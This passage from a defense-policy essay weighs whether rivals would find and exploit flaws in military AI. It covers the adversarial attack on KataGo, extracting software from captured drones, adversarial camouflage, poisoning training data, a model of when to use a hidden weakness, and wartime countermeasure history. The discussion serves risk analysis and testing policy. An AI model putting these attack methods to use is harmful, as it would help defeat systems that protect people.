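The best objection to drawing military lessons from these results is that an army would have far less access to its target than the Go attacker had. The Go attacker had a perfect copy of its target, which never changed, and it could lose hundreds of thousands of games without consequence. An army gets few engagements by comparison, loses lives and equipment in them, and may not find out why an enemy weapon missed. In a formal finding, the National Academies similarly concluded that attacks requiring unimpeded access to a model are unlikely to be practical against the protections on deployed Air Force systems.

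The history of KataGo partly supports the objection. Thousands of people, including enthusiasts and professionals, had used the program since 2019, and its developer knew about the weakness with rings. Yet as far as Wang and colleagues could tell, nobody had exploited it before they trained a program to search for an attack, which it found over a million games against a copy of KataGo.

But an attacker needs that kind of access only once, and only to a similar system. The expert who beat the public bot did so without a copy of it, using a strategy that a machine had worked out elsewhere. The National Academies qualified their own finding in the same way, since attackers can develop a method on a model they can reach and then use it on one they can't. Camouflage requires no access at all, as Geist and Lohn's point about manipulated inputs implies.

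How much the objection is worth therefore depends on what the rival has got hold of.

An attack drone that lands without exploding may carry a working copy of its recognition software. If the rival's engineers can extract it, they can run it as often as they like and inspect its internal workings, which the Go attacker could not do. Their only disadvantage compared with Wang and colleagues would be having to test attacks on a simulated battlefield rather than in the real setting, as is possible with computer Go. Encryption could prevent the extraction, and an update could make the copy out of date, though KataGo's updates changed the details of its flaw more than they removed it.

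A rival that buys or downloads the commercial model underneath a military product gets unlimited tries against a model related to its target. The Go results suggest that attacks developed this way will transfer poorly at first. An attacker that won 97 percent of its games against KataGo won 3.5 to 6.1 percent against related Go programs. The results also suggest that a little adjustment, or a person who understands why the attack works, can make up much of the difference.

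The rule of three also applies to a rival watching the system in combat. A flaw that shows up in 5 percent of engagements has about a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once in 60 of them, while a flaw that shows up once in a thousand takes about 3,000 to appear with the same probability. A short war may therefore end before the rival sees a rare flaw, but the rival is more likely to see it in a long war with thousands of drone attacks. The rival can also shorten the wait by experimenting. Suppose tanks under tarpaulins made up a twentieth of the testers' images. If the rival puts tarpaulins on half its tanks and compares losses, they make up half of the recognizer's targets, and a few dozen attacks may be enough to show the difference.

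## What a rival would invest in, and when it would strike

The second premise, that a capable rival will look for flaws and use them, concerns both what the rival spends money on and how long it will wait. A rival can defeat a system that relies on AI in many ways, some of which require no knowledge of AI. When it finds a weakness, it must also decide whether to use it immediately or keep it for a war. Open sources reveal a fair amount about what China pays for but very little about which weaknesses it is keeping for later, so the best guide to timing is a mathematical model from research on cyber conflict.

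### What each method requires

Jamming needs the least knowledge. A rival can cut a drone's radio link if it knows roughly which frequencies the link uses and has a strong enough transmitter. The main drawback is that a powerful transmitter reveals its own position. Decoys take a little more knowledge, because the builder must imitate whatever the sensor detects, such as shape, heat or radar reflection. But the builder can copy these from the real object without seeing the recognition software.

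Spoofing is harder, because a receiver accepts a false signal only if its format and timing are right. To make an adversarial pattern, a painted or printed design meant to make a recognizer fail, a rival needs a copy of the recognizer or of one trained in a similar way. To corrupt training data, it has to find out where the developer gets the data and reach it before training begins. To break into a military network, it needs people who will work on that one network, perhaps for years.

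| Method | What the rival must know | What it mainly pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Approximate frequencies | Transmitters, and losses when the enemy locates them |
| Decoys | What the real object looks like to the sensor | Materials, transport and crews |
| Spoofing | Exact format and timing of the signal | Transmitters and signal engineers |
| Adversarial patterns | The model, or a similar one | Specialists and computing, then paint |
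| Corrupted training data | The developer's sources of data | Access, long before any fighting |
| Network intrusion | One particular network and its defenses | Skilled teams over a long period |

In *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems*, Saltini (2024) argued that attacking an AI system often takes less expertise and fewer resources than designing and training one. The attack on KataGo fits this, although the attackers had unusually free access to their target. Saltini also pointed out that a rival who steals information about a model is likely to discover further ways to fool it. A successful intrusion could therefore give a rival the knowledge it needs to design adversarial patterns, so a rival that is good at breaking into networks may also become better at camouflage.

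### What China pays for

Chinese military thinking gives the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, a reason to invest in all of these methods. Stokes (2024), in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, explained that the PLA sees the networks that make American forces powerful as a vulnerability, because they make those forces depend on one another. China could attack the connections instead of fighting ship against ship. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) describes the PLA's core concept similarly, as using AI and large amounts of data to "identify and exploit weak points in the U.S. operational system". The concept is an ambition, and it concerns networks and sensors at least as much as AI models.

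The evidence of investment is strongest for jamming. According to the Pentagon, China already fields a range of ground-based jammers and is probably developing others designed to jam synthetic aperture radar, which produces pictures of the ground through cloud and darkness. Software that looks for launchers in those pictures would fail along with the radar. The Vanguard USA's *DIA says China could field orbital directed-energy weapons* (2026) reported a US intelligence assessment that Chinese forces routinely practice jamming satellite links in exercises. The Pentagon was less definite about spoofing, judging that China "likely intends" to put jammers in space, including devices that spoof satellite navigation.

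China also invests heavily in network intrusion. In the Volt Typhoon campaign, state-sponsored Chinese hackers entered American critical infrastructure and, in the Pentagon's judgment, gained positions they could use in a crisis, for example to disrupt military mobilization. The Pentagon expects the first targets in a conflict to include the military's logistics and its command, communications and surveillance systems. This doesn't show that the hackers were after AI models or training data, but they gained access and then apparently held it in reserve, which is the behavior most relevant to when a rival would strike.

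In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Many were for ways to find American ships and submarines or counter American satellites. One was for a library of fake video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages. The library was apparently meant to deceive people, but it could also mislead software that reads open sources.

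Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. Probasco and colleagues found no major weapons among them, and their collection contained nothing classified. A request proves only that some part of the PLA wanted something, but many probably did lead to purchases, since CSET separately counted 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in the same two years. CSET's earlier study of 343 contracts, *Harnessed Lightning*, found growing Chinese investment in information operations and in adaptive radar to "jam and blind" American sensor networks.

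Decoys hardly appear in this evidence, and they probably wouldn't even if China were buying thousands, because the researchers searched for purchases related to AI, which would not include an inflatable missile launcher. The closest requests in the 2026 study concern the reverse problem. One was for better recognition of camouflaged personnel, and others were for ways for missiles to tell targets from background clutter. An army that works on seeing through camouflage will learn which kinds are hard to see through, but it would still have to equip its own units with them.

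The evidence on corrupted training data is even weaker. China's wish to gain access to American networks is well documented, but a plan to poison a data set would be secret and would not appear in public tenders, so the lack of public evidence is little help in judging whether such a plan exists.

According to the U.S. Department of Defense, the PLA is developing professional "blue forces" that copy American equipment, organization and tactics, and it uses them in wargames and training. It is also studying how both sides in Ukraine use AI and uncrewed systems. These activities give the PLA some of the practice it cannot get from fighting the United States. But the blue forces will reveal weaknesses in American AI only if they include something close to that AI.

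### Research on camouflage

Chinese researchers publish a good deal on adversarial patterns for vehicles, and two of their methods have become standard points of comparison. Dual Attention Suppression (2021) draws a recognizer's attention away from the vehicle while trying to keep the pattern inconspicuous to people. It came from Beihang University in Beijing, which does a lot of defense research. The Full-coverage Camouflage Attack (2022) paints the vehicle's whole surface so that the pattern works from many angles. Researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Science co-wrote the paper.

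The military affiliation shows that the PLA has people who understand the technique, but a published paper does not show that the PLA has fielded it. Liu, Wang and colleagues at the Harbin Institute of Technology, another university with close ties to the defense industry, compared both methods with their own in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026). The paper reports that such camouflage often becomes much less effective against a recognizer its designers have not seen, and that a "massive gap" remains between what these attacks can do and what real use would require. It also reports progress from designing a pattern against several recognizers at once. The researchers had a reason to stress the failings of older methods because they were promoting a new one, but the weak transfer of the Go attacks would also lead one to expect these failings.

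Before an army could rely on such a pattern, it would have to paint many vehicles, keep the paint effective under mud and damage, and have reason to believe it worked against a particular American seeker. No public source shows that the PLA has done this, but the PLA does know about the weakness. CSET found Chinese experts worrying that reliance on AI would leave their own systems open to adversarial examples.

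The United States pays for similar work. The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran a program called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), which developed defenses and built attacks to test them. A later DARPA program, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), aims to assemble a red team that attacks battlefield AI with physical tricks, adversarial examples, intrusion and electronic warfare. Both programs are meant to protect American systems, but an article in Breaking Defense (2021) urged the Pentagon to fund adversarial AI research that exploits weaknesses in Chinese systems, and Probasco and colleagues recommended more spending on deception against Chinese sensors. If American analysts consider such weaknesses worth exploiting, Chinese planners probably do too.

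Analysts have less need to infer Russia's intentions from research papers, because its forces have been jamming and deceiving Ukrainian weapons for years. Saltini also cited Russia's heavy spending on cyber operations. Russia matters to the premise mainly because it shows that a rival can do a lot of damage with the cheaper methods in the table without leading in AI.

### When to use a hidden weakness

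Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, modeled when someone with a secret way into an opponent's computers should use it. Using it now brings a gain but may reveal the weakness, which the opponent will then fix. Waiting keeps the weakness secret, but the opponent may fix it anyway. A rival that has found a pattern or signal that defeats an AI system faces the same choice.

In the model, the stakes s vary from year to year. The owner knows this year's stakes but only the probabilities for later years. The owner picks a threshold T and uses the weakness whenever the stakes reach it. Stealth, S, is the chance that the weakness will still work next year if the owner uses it now. Persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work next year if the owner does not. The discount rate w reflects the fact that a gain next year is worth less than one today, and G(T) is the average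 gain in the years when the owner acts. The value V of holding the weakness is then

V = Pr(s ≥ T)·(G(T) + wSV) + (1 − Pr(s ≥ T))·wPV

The left-hand part covers years when the owner strikes, takes the gain and keeps the weakness with probability S. The right-hand part covers years when the owner waits and keeps it with probability P. Solving for V gives

V = Pr(s ≥ T)·G(T) / [1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ T)·w(P − S)]

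Suppose, for example, that the stakes are equally likely to be 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. Axelrod and Iliev suggested this skewed set of values because the most important events in international affairs matter far more than ordinary ones. Let w be 0.9, and let S be 0.2, so a weakness rarely survives being used. The table gives V for two levels of persistence.

| Strike when stakes reach | Value if P = 0.9 | Value if P = 0.5 |
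|---|---|---|
| 1 (every year) | 12.8 | 12.8 |
| 2 | 14.5 | 13.3 |
| 4 | 16.4 | 13.7 |
| 8 | 18.5 | 13.6 |
| 16 | 20.0 | 12.5 |
| 32 | 18.1 | 9.0 |

With P at 0.9, the owner does best to wait until the stakes reach 16, so it holds back in four years out of six. If P is only 0.5, the owner should strike at 4, because the weakness may not last. High stealth also favors early use. If S is 0.8 and P is 0.9, the best threshold is also 4.

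Jamming often keeps working after the victim notices it, because countering it takes a new radio or a new way to navigate. In the model's terms its stealth is high, even though everyone can detect it, so a rival has little reason to save it. A pattern calculated to fool one recognizer is more likely to stop working once the victim collects pictures of it and retrains, so a rival has more reason to save it for a major war. In peacetime and small conflicts, a military will therefore mostly encounter methods that survive use. Testers who copied only those would miss the ones a rival was saving.

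Axelrod and Iliev warned against judging one's own vulnerability by what happens when the stakes are low. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 percent chance that China has a working attack on a certain recognizer, and three calm years then pass without China using one. If China would save the attack for a war, the estimate should stay at 50 percent, because the calm years would look the same whether or not China had it. If China would instead have a 10 percent chance of rashly using the attack in each calm year, there would be a 73 percent chance of it going unused for all three, and the estimate should fall only to 42 percent.

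Rivals do sometimes act rashly. Axelrod and Iliev's example is China's halt of rare-earth exports to put pressure on Japan in 2010. China controlled 97 percent of the world's exports, and its hold would probably have lasted for years. Halting exports over the arrest of a trawler captain prompted Japan, the United States and others to invest in production elsewhere. In the model this was a mistake, because the weapon had high persistence and low stealth.

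A rival that waits also risks losing the weakness, and how fast that would happen with AI is uncertain. For ordinary software, Axelrod and Iliev cited evidence that other people independently rediscovered only about 3 to 5 percent of vulnerabilities in two web browsers over three years, which implies a P close to 1. P might be much lower for a military that replaced its models every month, unless the flaw carried over between versions, as KataGo's did. Testing that finds flaws also lowers P, and a rival who expects this should strike earlier and at lower stakes.

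A rival that waits also gives up the chance to find out whether its attack works. The tarpaulin experiment described earlier is possible only once a war has begun. Before that, the rival has to rely on a captured copy or a simulation, and a cautious commander might not risk an operation on either. This is probably the best reason to doubt that hidden attacks on AI would decide the first days of a war.

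Axelrod and Iliev left out the interaction between two sides that can both attack, and they admitted that gains are hard to estimate. Estimates of the gains should account for political losses, such as the precedent set by the Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026) noted that researchers have paid little attention to how disrupting AI systems could threaten strategic stability, so these losses are especially unclear for military AI.

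### If the rival is weaker than claimed

Much of the evidence about China comes from American officials and analysts, and threat assessments can overstate the danger. Bresnick, in *China Bets Big on Military AI*, urged Americans to "right-size the threat", citing China's dependence on foreign chips and doubts about whether the PLA has enough technically skilled people. Chinese experts quoted in CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* worried about using untrustworthy AI in war and about the PLA's own testing. The Pentagon noted that the PLA has not fought in decades and that corruption investigations have removed senior commanders. The Breaking Defense article reported that none of about 350 Chinese military AI contracts focused on resilient networks or secure data.

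Most of these weaknesses concern China's own use of AI, not its ability to defeat someone else's, but they are a reason to consider a lower chance of exploitation, which is x in the earlier model of testing time. The next table lowers x and keeps the other numbers the same (k = 0.2, q0 = 0.6, B = 10 and c = 0.3). It shows results for a loss L of 10, as before, and for a loss of 50, which might describe a system that a whole force relies on. "Gain" is the system's value after the best length of testing minus its value with none.

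| Chance of exploitation (x) | Best length of testing, L = 10 | Gain, L = 10 | Best length of testing, L = 50 | Gain, L = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 9.3 months | 5.3 | 14.8 months | 22.9 |
| 0.4 | 5.8 months | 1.6 | 11.3 months | 9.5 |
| 0.2 | 2.4 months | 0.2 | 7.8 months | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | None | 0 | 4.4 months | 0.8 |

Each time x halves, the best length of testing falls by about three and a half months, until it reaches zero. Inflated claims about a rival therefore matter, because someone who thinks x is 0.2 instead of 0.8 should want about seven months less testing. If L is 10 and x is below 0.125, the best policy is to field the system at once, considering only enemy exploitation.

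In the timing model, a patient rival may seldom exploit flaws, but it does so when the loss is greatest, so combining a low x with an average L would underestimate the danger. At x = 0.2, 7.8 months of testing are justified if the rival strikes only when L is 50, compared with 2.4 months if it strikes when L is 10.

Underestimating x can also do more harm than overestimating it. Suppose L is 10 and a military tests for 9.3 months because it believes x is 0.8, when x is really 0.2. It ends up about 1.0 worse off than if it had known the truth. If it instead tests for 2.4 months because it believes x is 0.2, when x is really 0.8, it ends up 2.4 worse off. With these numbers, a planner who could not decide between the two estimates should lean toward the higher one. The advantage of doing so could disappear if delay were much more harmful (a higher c), so an advocate of speed would do better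 to argue about c than about whether China is as capable as the Pentagon believes.

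## How quickly new weapons were countered in the past

AI weapons have a short combat record, so evidence on the third premise, that attacks work in war as well as in a laboratory, has to come partly from older weapons. The closest parallels are weapons that relied on a sensor or a radio signal, because an opponent could defeat them by changing what they received. The useful facts about each are when it came into use, how soon an effective countermeasure followed, how much difference the countermeasure made, and whether a trial against a thoughtful opponent would have exposed the weakness first. The fastest countermeasure took about two weeks, and at least one weapon was never countered.

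### Magnetic mines and radio beams

In the autumn of 1939 Germany began laying magnetic mines around British ports. A magnetic mine lies on the seabed and explodes when a passing ship's steel hull disturbs the magnetic field around the mine. British minesweepers cleared ordinary mines by cutting the cables that held them in place, which did not work on a mine with no cable. In November 1939 mines of all types sank 27 merchant ships, totaling about 121,000 tons.

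On November 23, 1939, a naval team dismantled a magnetic mine that a German aircraft had dropped on tidal mud near Shoeburyness, in the Thames estuary. The Royal Navy learned how large a magnetic disturbance set off the mine, and in which direction. Its scientists already had two countermeasures in mind. Degaussing used an electric current in a cable around the hull to cancel most of a ship's magnetism. In a new kind of sweep, two ships towed long cables that sent pulses of current through the water and set off mines at a safe distance. Both were in use by early spring, and in March 1940 mines sank 14 ships totaling about 36,000 tons. Part of the fall in losses may have come from changes in how many mines the Germans laid.

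No trial was needed to discover how magnetic mines worked, since Britain had laid its own off the Belgian coast in 1918. Yet it entered the Second World War with hardly any ships protected against them. Germany started with a small stock, which some historians consider a blunder because it gave the British a specimen to study before there were enough mines to do decisive harm. Germany later added mines triggered by sound and, in 1944, mines triggered by water pressure.

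Knickebein ("crooked leg") was a German radio system for bombing at night. A transmitter on the continent sent a narrow beam over the target. The pilot heard dots on one side of the beam, dashes on the other and a steady note in the middle. The crew dropped the bombs when they reached a second beam that crossed the first.

The bombers picked up the beams with their ordinary blind-landing receivers, so they carried no equipment that looked suspicious. But British engineers who examined a receiver from a wrecked bomber found it far more sensitive than a landing aid needed to be. R. V. Jones, a physicist in Air Ministry intelligence, used this finding, an intercepted message and remarks by prisoners to infer that the beams existed, and on June 21, 1940, an RAF aircraft found them over England. The first jammers were modified hospital equipment. By the time heavy night raids on London began in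 September, the RAF had transmitters built for jamming.

The number of bombs the jamming sent astray is uncertain, because German crews had other ways of finding a city as large as London. Germany also had a successor ready, X-Gerät, which used higher frequencies. A specialist unit used it to mark targets with fires for the bombers behind, including in the raid on Coventry on November 14. By Jones's later account, the British were jamming X-Gerät that night and had most of the details right, but their signal had the wrong pitch, so filters in the German receivers removed it.

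### Window

The German defense against night bombers in 1943 depended on radar. In each sector, one radar followed a bomber, another followed a German fighter, and a ground controller directed the fighter pilot toward the bomber. Searchlights and anti-aircraft guns used the same type of radar, the Würzburg, which had entered service in 1940.

A strip of foil half as long as a radar's wavelength returns a strong echo. For the Würzburg radar, that meant strips about 27 centimeters long, and a bundle of them falling slowly through the air looked like an aircraft on the screen. British scientists had suggested a similar idea in 1937, and in early 1942 Joan Curran, a researcher at Britain's main radar laboratory, turned it into a practical method, code-named Window. The Germans called theirs Düppel, and *Düppel considerations*, an essay on the German program, dates their work on it from 1941.

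Neither side used the strips at first. According to the RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window*, each feared that the other would copy them and use them against its own radar. Frederick Lindemann, the British government's leading scientific adviser, warned that a copied Window could make a new Blitz possible, and the commands responsible for defending Britain blocked its use until July 1943. By most accounts, Hermann Göring, who commanded the Luftwaffe, restricted knowledge of the German tests so tightly that radar engineers could not work on a remedy.

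Several things changed the British view. In February 1942 paratroopers brought back parts of a Würzburg radar from the French coast, and further reconnaissance showed that German radars worked in no more than three frequency ranges. Britain also had new radars with much shorter wavelengths, which it expected to be less affected by German foil. Its own bomber force had also grown.

The RAF first dropped Window over Hamburg on the night of July 24, 1943. Searchlights wandered, guns fired at random and night fighters failed to find the bombers. The Bomber Command diary entry *Hamburg* records 12 of 791 aircraft lost, or 1.5 percent. An entry for an earlier raid, also headed *Hamburg*, records 29 of 403 lost, or 7.2 percent, but that was a bad night. The campaign against the Ruhr in the spring and early summer of 1943 is a fairer comparison. Bomber Command lost a little under 5 percent of its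 aircraft per raid in that campaign, and at that rate it would have lost about 37 bombers over Hamburg.

The advantage shrank quickly. Losses on the other three big raids on Hamburg, the last on August 2, were 2.2, 3.6 and 4.1 percent, although a thunderstorm contributed to the last figure. On August 31, about five weeks after Window's first use, Bomber Command lost 47 of 622 aircraft over Berlin, or 7.6 percent, according to the Government of Canada's *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After*, a chapter of the official history of the Canadian air force. Losses also exceeded 6 percent on another Berlin raid three nights later.

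Berlin was a longer flight than Hamburg, so these figures exaggerate the German recovery. Seventeen of the 47 aircraft lost were Stirlings, an obsolescent type with a loss rate of 16 percent that night. Without the Stirlings, the loss rate was about 5.8 percent, still nearly four times the rate on the first night of Window.

Germany recovered quickly partly because it had already been testing an alternative to radar. The Luftwaffe sent fighters to hunt by eye over the target, where fires, searchlights and parachute flares lit up the bombers from below or above. The officer behind this tactic, known as Wild Boar, had first tried it over Cologne three weeks before the Hamburg raid. "Radar had nothing to do with our success that night", recalled the radar operator of one crew that shot down two bombers over Berlin. The Germans still could not see through the foil with radar, and stragglers outside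 the cloud of strips suffered the most.

The Germans lost many fighters using Wild Boar, especially in bad weather, and later gave it up. Its successor used twin-engined fighters that joined the stream of bombers and stayed with it. They carried a new radar with a longer wavelength, which the existing strips did not affect. On March 30, 1944, Bomber Command lost 95 of 795 aircraft on a raid against Nuremberg, its worst night of the war. The British fully understood the new radar only in July 1944, when a German crew mistakenly landed an aircraft carrying it at an English airfield. They then dropped longer strips to counter it.

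Window also kept some of its value. Smithsonian Magazine (2023) reports an estimate that the American version saved about 600 heavy-bomber crews in Europe and 200 B-29 crews in the Pacific, though these numbers are uncertain because nobody could count the saved crews directly. A countermeasure can need as much testing as the weapon it is meant to defeat. The first American trials failed because the strips stuck together and fell in clumps, and a Navy engineer fixed this by designing a cartridge that gave them a static charge.

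By 1943 Lindemann's fear was exaggerated. German bombers first used foil over Britain on the night of October 7, about eleven weeks after Hamburg. They used it again over London in early 1944, but there were few bombers and British fighters often found them anyway. German foil worked better at Bari, Italy, in December 1943, where it deceived Allied radar. Lindemann may have been right in 1942, when the Luftwaffe was stronger and British radar was easier to fool. The harm done by waiting is also hard to judge. Bomber Command lost about 870 aircraft over the Ruhr in the months before Hamburg, and Window would have saved many of them, but the Germans would also have started recovering from it sooner.

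This history suggests that fixing a flaw can take much more work than finding it. Both air forces had tested the foil and knew that it blinded their own radar, yet Germany still had no remedy in service more than a year later. The remedy would have been a radar on another wavelength, which takes a long time to design and build, and German secrecy excluded the engineers who might have started work on it. In the earlier model of testing time, k, the rate of removal, was close to zero even though German testers had found the flaw.

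Window also fits Axelrod and Iliev's account of when to use a hidden weakness. It had high persistence, because neither side was fixing its radar, and low stealth, because the first raid would drop the strips over Germany and reveal the secret. Under those conditions their model favors waiting for high stakes, and both sides did wait. During that year neither air force could have learned anything about its own vulnerability from the other's behavior.

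### Two homing torpedoes

In September 1943 German submarines began using the Zaunkönig, a torpedo that steered toward the sound of a ship's propellers, against the escorts of Atlantic convoys. In its first large battle, around two convoys between September 20 and 24, the Allies lost three escorts, and a fourth never returned to service. By the end of the month American escorts were towing noise-makers a few hundred meters behind them. The British version, Foxer, was much louder than a propeller, so the torpedo circled it until its battery ran down.

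The Allies countered Germany's Zaunkönig acoustic torpedo quickly because they had some warning of it and had been building an acoustic torpedo themselves. But Foxer, the noisemaking decoy their ships towed, drowned out the ships' own sonar, and submarines could hear it from far away. By a commonly quoted count, submarines fired about 640 Zaunkönigs during the war and sank about 45 ships with them.

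The Germans did not notice how poorly the torpedo was doing. A submarine had to dive after firing, in case the torpedo turned back on it, so the crew heard an explosion without seeing what had exploded. Many torpedoes went off in a ship's wake or at the end of their run. After the September battle the German command credited its crews with about a dozen escorts, when the actual number was three or four. German engineers designed a successor that could ignore Foxer, but they finished testing it only as Germany surrendered, and no submarine fired one in action. Someone who wants weapons fielded faster could fairly cite this case, because the countermeasure was known and the improved weapon came too late.

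Germany apparently never identified the Allies' own acoustic torpedo, and so never built a countermeasure, although a noise-maker of some kind would probably have worked. American engineers gave the torpedo the misleading name Mark 24 mine, and crews had orders not to use it where a surfaced submarine could see it. Aircraft began dropping it on submerged submarines in May 1943 and sank about 37 with it.

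The Zaunkönig and the Mark 24 used the same principle and entered service in the same year. The Zaunkönig met an effective countermeasure in about two weeks, but the Mark 24 never did. An escort that survived a Zaunkönig attack could report it, and other ships nearby saw what happened. A submarine hit by a Mark 24 usually sank with everyone who could have described the attack.

### Sensors on the Ho Chi Minh trail

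In Operation Igloo White, from 1968 to 1973, the United States tried to automate the search for trucks on the Ho Chi Minh trail, the network of roads through Laos that supplied North Vietnamese forces in the South. Aircraft dropped thousands of sensors that detected sound or ground vibrations, and other aircraft relayed the signals to a computer center in Thailand. Analysts there worked out where a convoy was heading and sent attack planes. Igloo White resembles a modern decision-support system more closely than any other weapon of its time.

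The North Vietnamese responded to the sensors by building more roads, repairing them quickly, moving at night and putting more anti-aircraft guns along the route. These measures did not require any understanding of the sensors, and they are better documented than the popular stories of fooling the sensors by playing recordings of trucks, driving cattle past them or hanging up containers of urine to confuse chemical detectors. The North Vietnamese may have done all of these things, but nobody knows how often or with what effect.

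There is also no reliable figure for the effect. The Air Force claimed to have destroyed so many trucks that American intelligence agencies heavily discounted its figures. The bombing campaign ended on March 29, 1972, and the next day North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks and heavy artillery, some of which had come down the trail. The sensors did help in a narrower job during the siege of the Marine base at Khe Sanh in early 1968, when American gunners used them to find troops massing nearby and could fire within minutes.

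Here too, the side using the system learned little from its own results. Analysts in Thailand judged the system largely by its signals and by what pilots thought they had hit, and a recording of a truck would have looked like a success by both measures. American troops acting as the enemy at home could easily have tried such a recording, but they would have had more trouble imitating the thousands of laborers who repaired the roads.

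### Satellite-guided munitions in Ukraine

The best recent evidence comes from American weapons that steer by GPS. American aircraft first used JDAM, a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one, in 1999, and American artillery began firing Excalibur, a guided 155 mm shell, in 2007. Both worked well for years, but against opponents who could not jam GPS as Russia could.

Confidential Ukrainian assessments, which the Washington Post obtained and the Sun Journal also published, show that the hit rate of Excalibur shells fell from above 50 percent in early 2023 to below 10 percent some months later. Two Ukrainian artillery commanders told the New York Times, in an account published in The Japan Times (2024), that their military had stopped using the weapons that jamming had made inaccurate. Further New York Times figures, summarized by Kyiv Post, covered nearly 3,000 shells and showed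 a drop in the hit rate from 55 percent in January 2023 to 6 percent in August.

A much faster decline is often quoted. In *Too Critical to Fail*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, Patt (2024) said that efficiency fell from 70 percent to 6 percent in six weeks, and credited the figure to Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank. That may describe one part of the front. The seven-month figures are safer to use because they rest on a stated number of shells and named fronts. Patt, who was arguing that the military should update its software faster, also said that a new weapon is at its best for only about two weeks. That is too pessimistic as a general rule, since some weapons in Ukraine stayed effective for many months.

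Even the slower decline is less certain than it looks. The Ukrainian analysts cautioned that gunners fired far fewer shells late in the period and that nobody observed where many of them landed. The small number of observed shells can't explain the fall by itself. If observers had seen only 50 shells land in August and three had hit, the true rate would still very likely be between about 1 and 17 percent, well below 55 percent. It is harder to rule out that the shells they saw were unrepresentative.

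The reported cost per hit does not quite match the reported hit rates either. It rose from $300,000 to $1.9 million, a little more than sixfold. If the price per shell stayed constant, the fall in the hit rate from 55 to 6 percent should have raised it about ninefold, to $2.75 million. A cost of $1.9 million corresponds to a hit rate of about 9 percent. The figures may come from different months.

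Jamming may also not be the only cause. Kyiv Post pointed out that crews might have entered poor coordinates, especially for the target's height, or skipped steps in a time-consuming procedure. It also noted that nobody had published what counted as a hit. Guided shells from other countries became less accurate too, including some that did not use GPS, and the Ukrainians could not say why. The evidence for jamming is stronger in the JDAM case, because accuracy fell within weeks of the bomb's arrival in February 2023, with some bombs missing by as much as three-quarters of a mile. In June 2023, RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* discussed leaked American documents on the problem.

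JDAM's hit rate then partly recovered. The United States and the manufacturers delivered improved guidance in May, the Russians stepped up their jamming, and the hit rate reached a low in July, but it was above 60 percent for much of the year. A smaller American bomb, the GBU-39, reached Ukraine in November 2023, and nearly 90 percent of those dropped from aircraft hit their targets. A ground-launched version did badly, however. William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said troops will "try it three times and then they just throw it aside", referring to an adapted weapon that experts took to be this one.

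A senior American defense official said the Pentagon had expected Russian jamming to defeat some of these munitions. But it had not fielded a fix, at least for Excalibur. Britain's Storm Shadow cruise missile resisted jamming better because it can also navigate in two ways that don't use GPS, including by comparing the ground below with a stored map. A trial comparing how these weapons performed under jamming could have shown Ukraine which ones to rely on before Russia jammed them. Such a trial might have been more useful than another demonstration that GPS signals are weak.

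Analysts often learn that a weapon has become less effective well before they learn why. Reports say that Patriot interceptors have become less successful against Russia's Iskander ballistic missiles, possibly because Russia changed the missiles' software. RUSI's *Iskander* weighed this against other explanations without settling on one, and urged caution about intercept rates in general.

### Weapons that paid before an answer came

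The proximity fuze was a tiny radio in the nose of a shell. It sent out a signal, detected the reflection from an aircraft and exploded the shell when the shell came close, so gunners no longer had to guess when it should explode. The cruiser USS Helena shot down a Japanese aircraft with it in January 1943. That year proximity shells made up about a quarter of the heavy anti-aircraft shells the US Navy fired and accounted for about half of the hits, so each was roughly three times as effective as an ordinary shell.

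The U.S. Navy at first allowed the proximity fuze only over water, so that duds would sink instead of falling into enemy hands. Armies began using it generally on land in December 1944. That winter, fearing that Germany had captured some of the fuzes, American engineers built a jammer that made the shells explode too early in trials. No enemy is known to have used such a jammer in combat, although the fuze had been in service for two and a half years by the end of the war.

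The Navy fielded the fuze quickly but only after a realistic trial, so this case does not show that skipping tests helped. In August 1942 the cruiser USS Cleveland fired the new shells at radio-controlled aircraft and shot down all the targets available, and the fuze went into action five months later. Secrecy protected it from then on. The Department of War gives up that protection with its 30-day target for commercial models.

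Britain faced a similar choice over the cavity magnetron, which two physicists at Birmingham University first ran in February 1940. It made possible powerful radar sets that worked at a wavelength of about 10 centimeters and were small enough to fit in an aircraft. Commanders argued over whether to fly it above enemy territory, since its copper block would survive almost any crash. They decided to use it, and within days of its first bombing raid, in early 1943, Germany recovered one from a bomber that came down near Rotterdam.

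British patrol aircraft began hunting submarines with magnetron radar in March 1943. German submarines carried receivers that warned of the older radar but could not detect the new one. Germany lost 41 submarines in May, though codebreaking, longer-range aircraft and more escorts also contributed. Although German engineers had a captured set, the navy spent part of the summer suspecting that its own receivers were giving the submarines away. A receiver for the new wavelength reached submarines only that autumn, and the early ones worked badly. German night fighters also got a version, which let them find bombers by the bombers' own radar. The British had about seven months of advantage at sea before the new submarine receivers arrived, which was probably worth more than keeping the radar secret.

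### Which weapons people remember

Historians like stories in which a scientist defeats a secret weapon, so a collection of famous cases will overrepresent weapons that were countered quickly. Suppose opponents countered 30 of 100 new weapons within a year, and historians wrote about 27 of those 30 but only 21 of the other 70. A reader would find 48 accounts, 27 of them about weapons countered within a year, and conclude that the share was 56 percent when it was actually 30 percent.

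Other gaps bias the record in the opposite direction. Histories rarely include weapons that a military dropped because troops playing the enemy easily beat them in trials. They also omit countermeasures that nobody detected and attacks that a rival saved for a war that never came. The net effect of these biases is unknown, so the cases can't show how long it typically takes to counter a new weapon. They are better evidence about the conditions under which opponents succeed.

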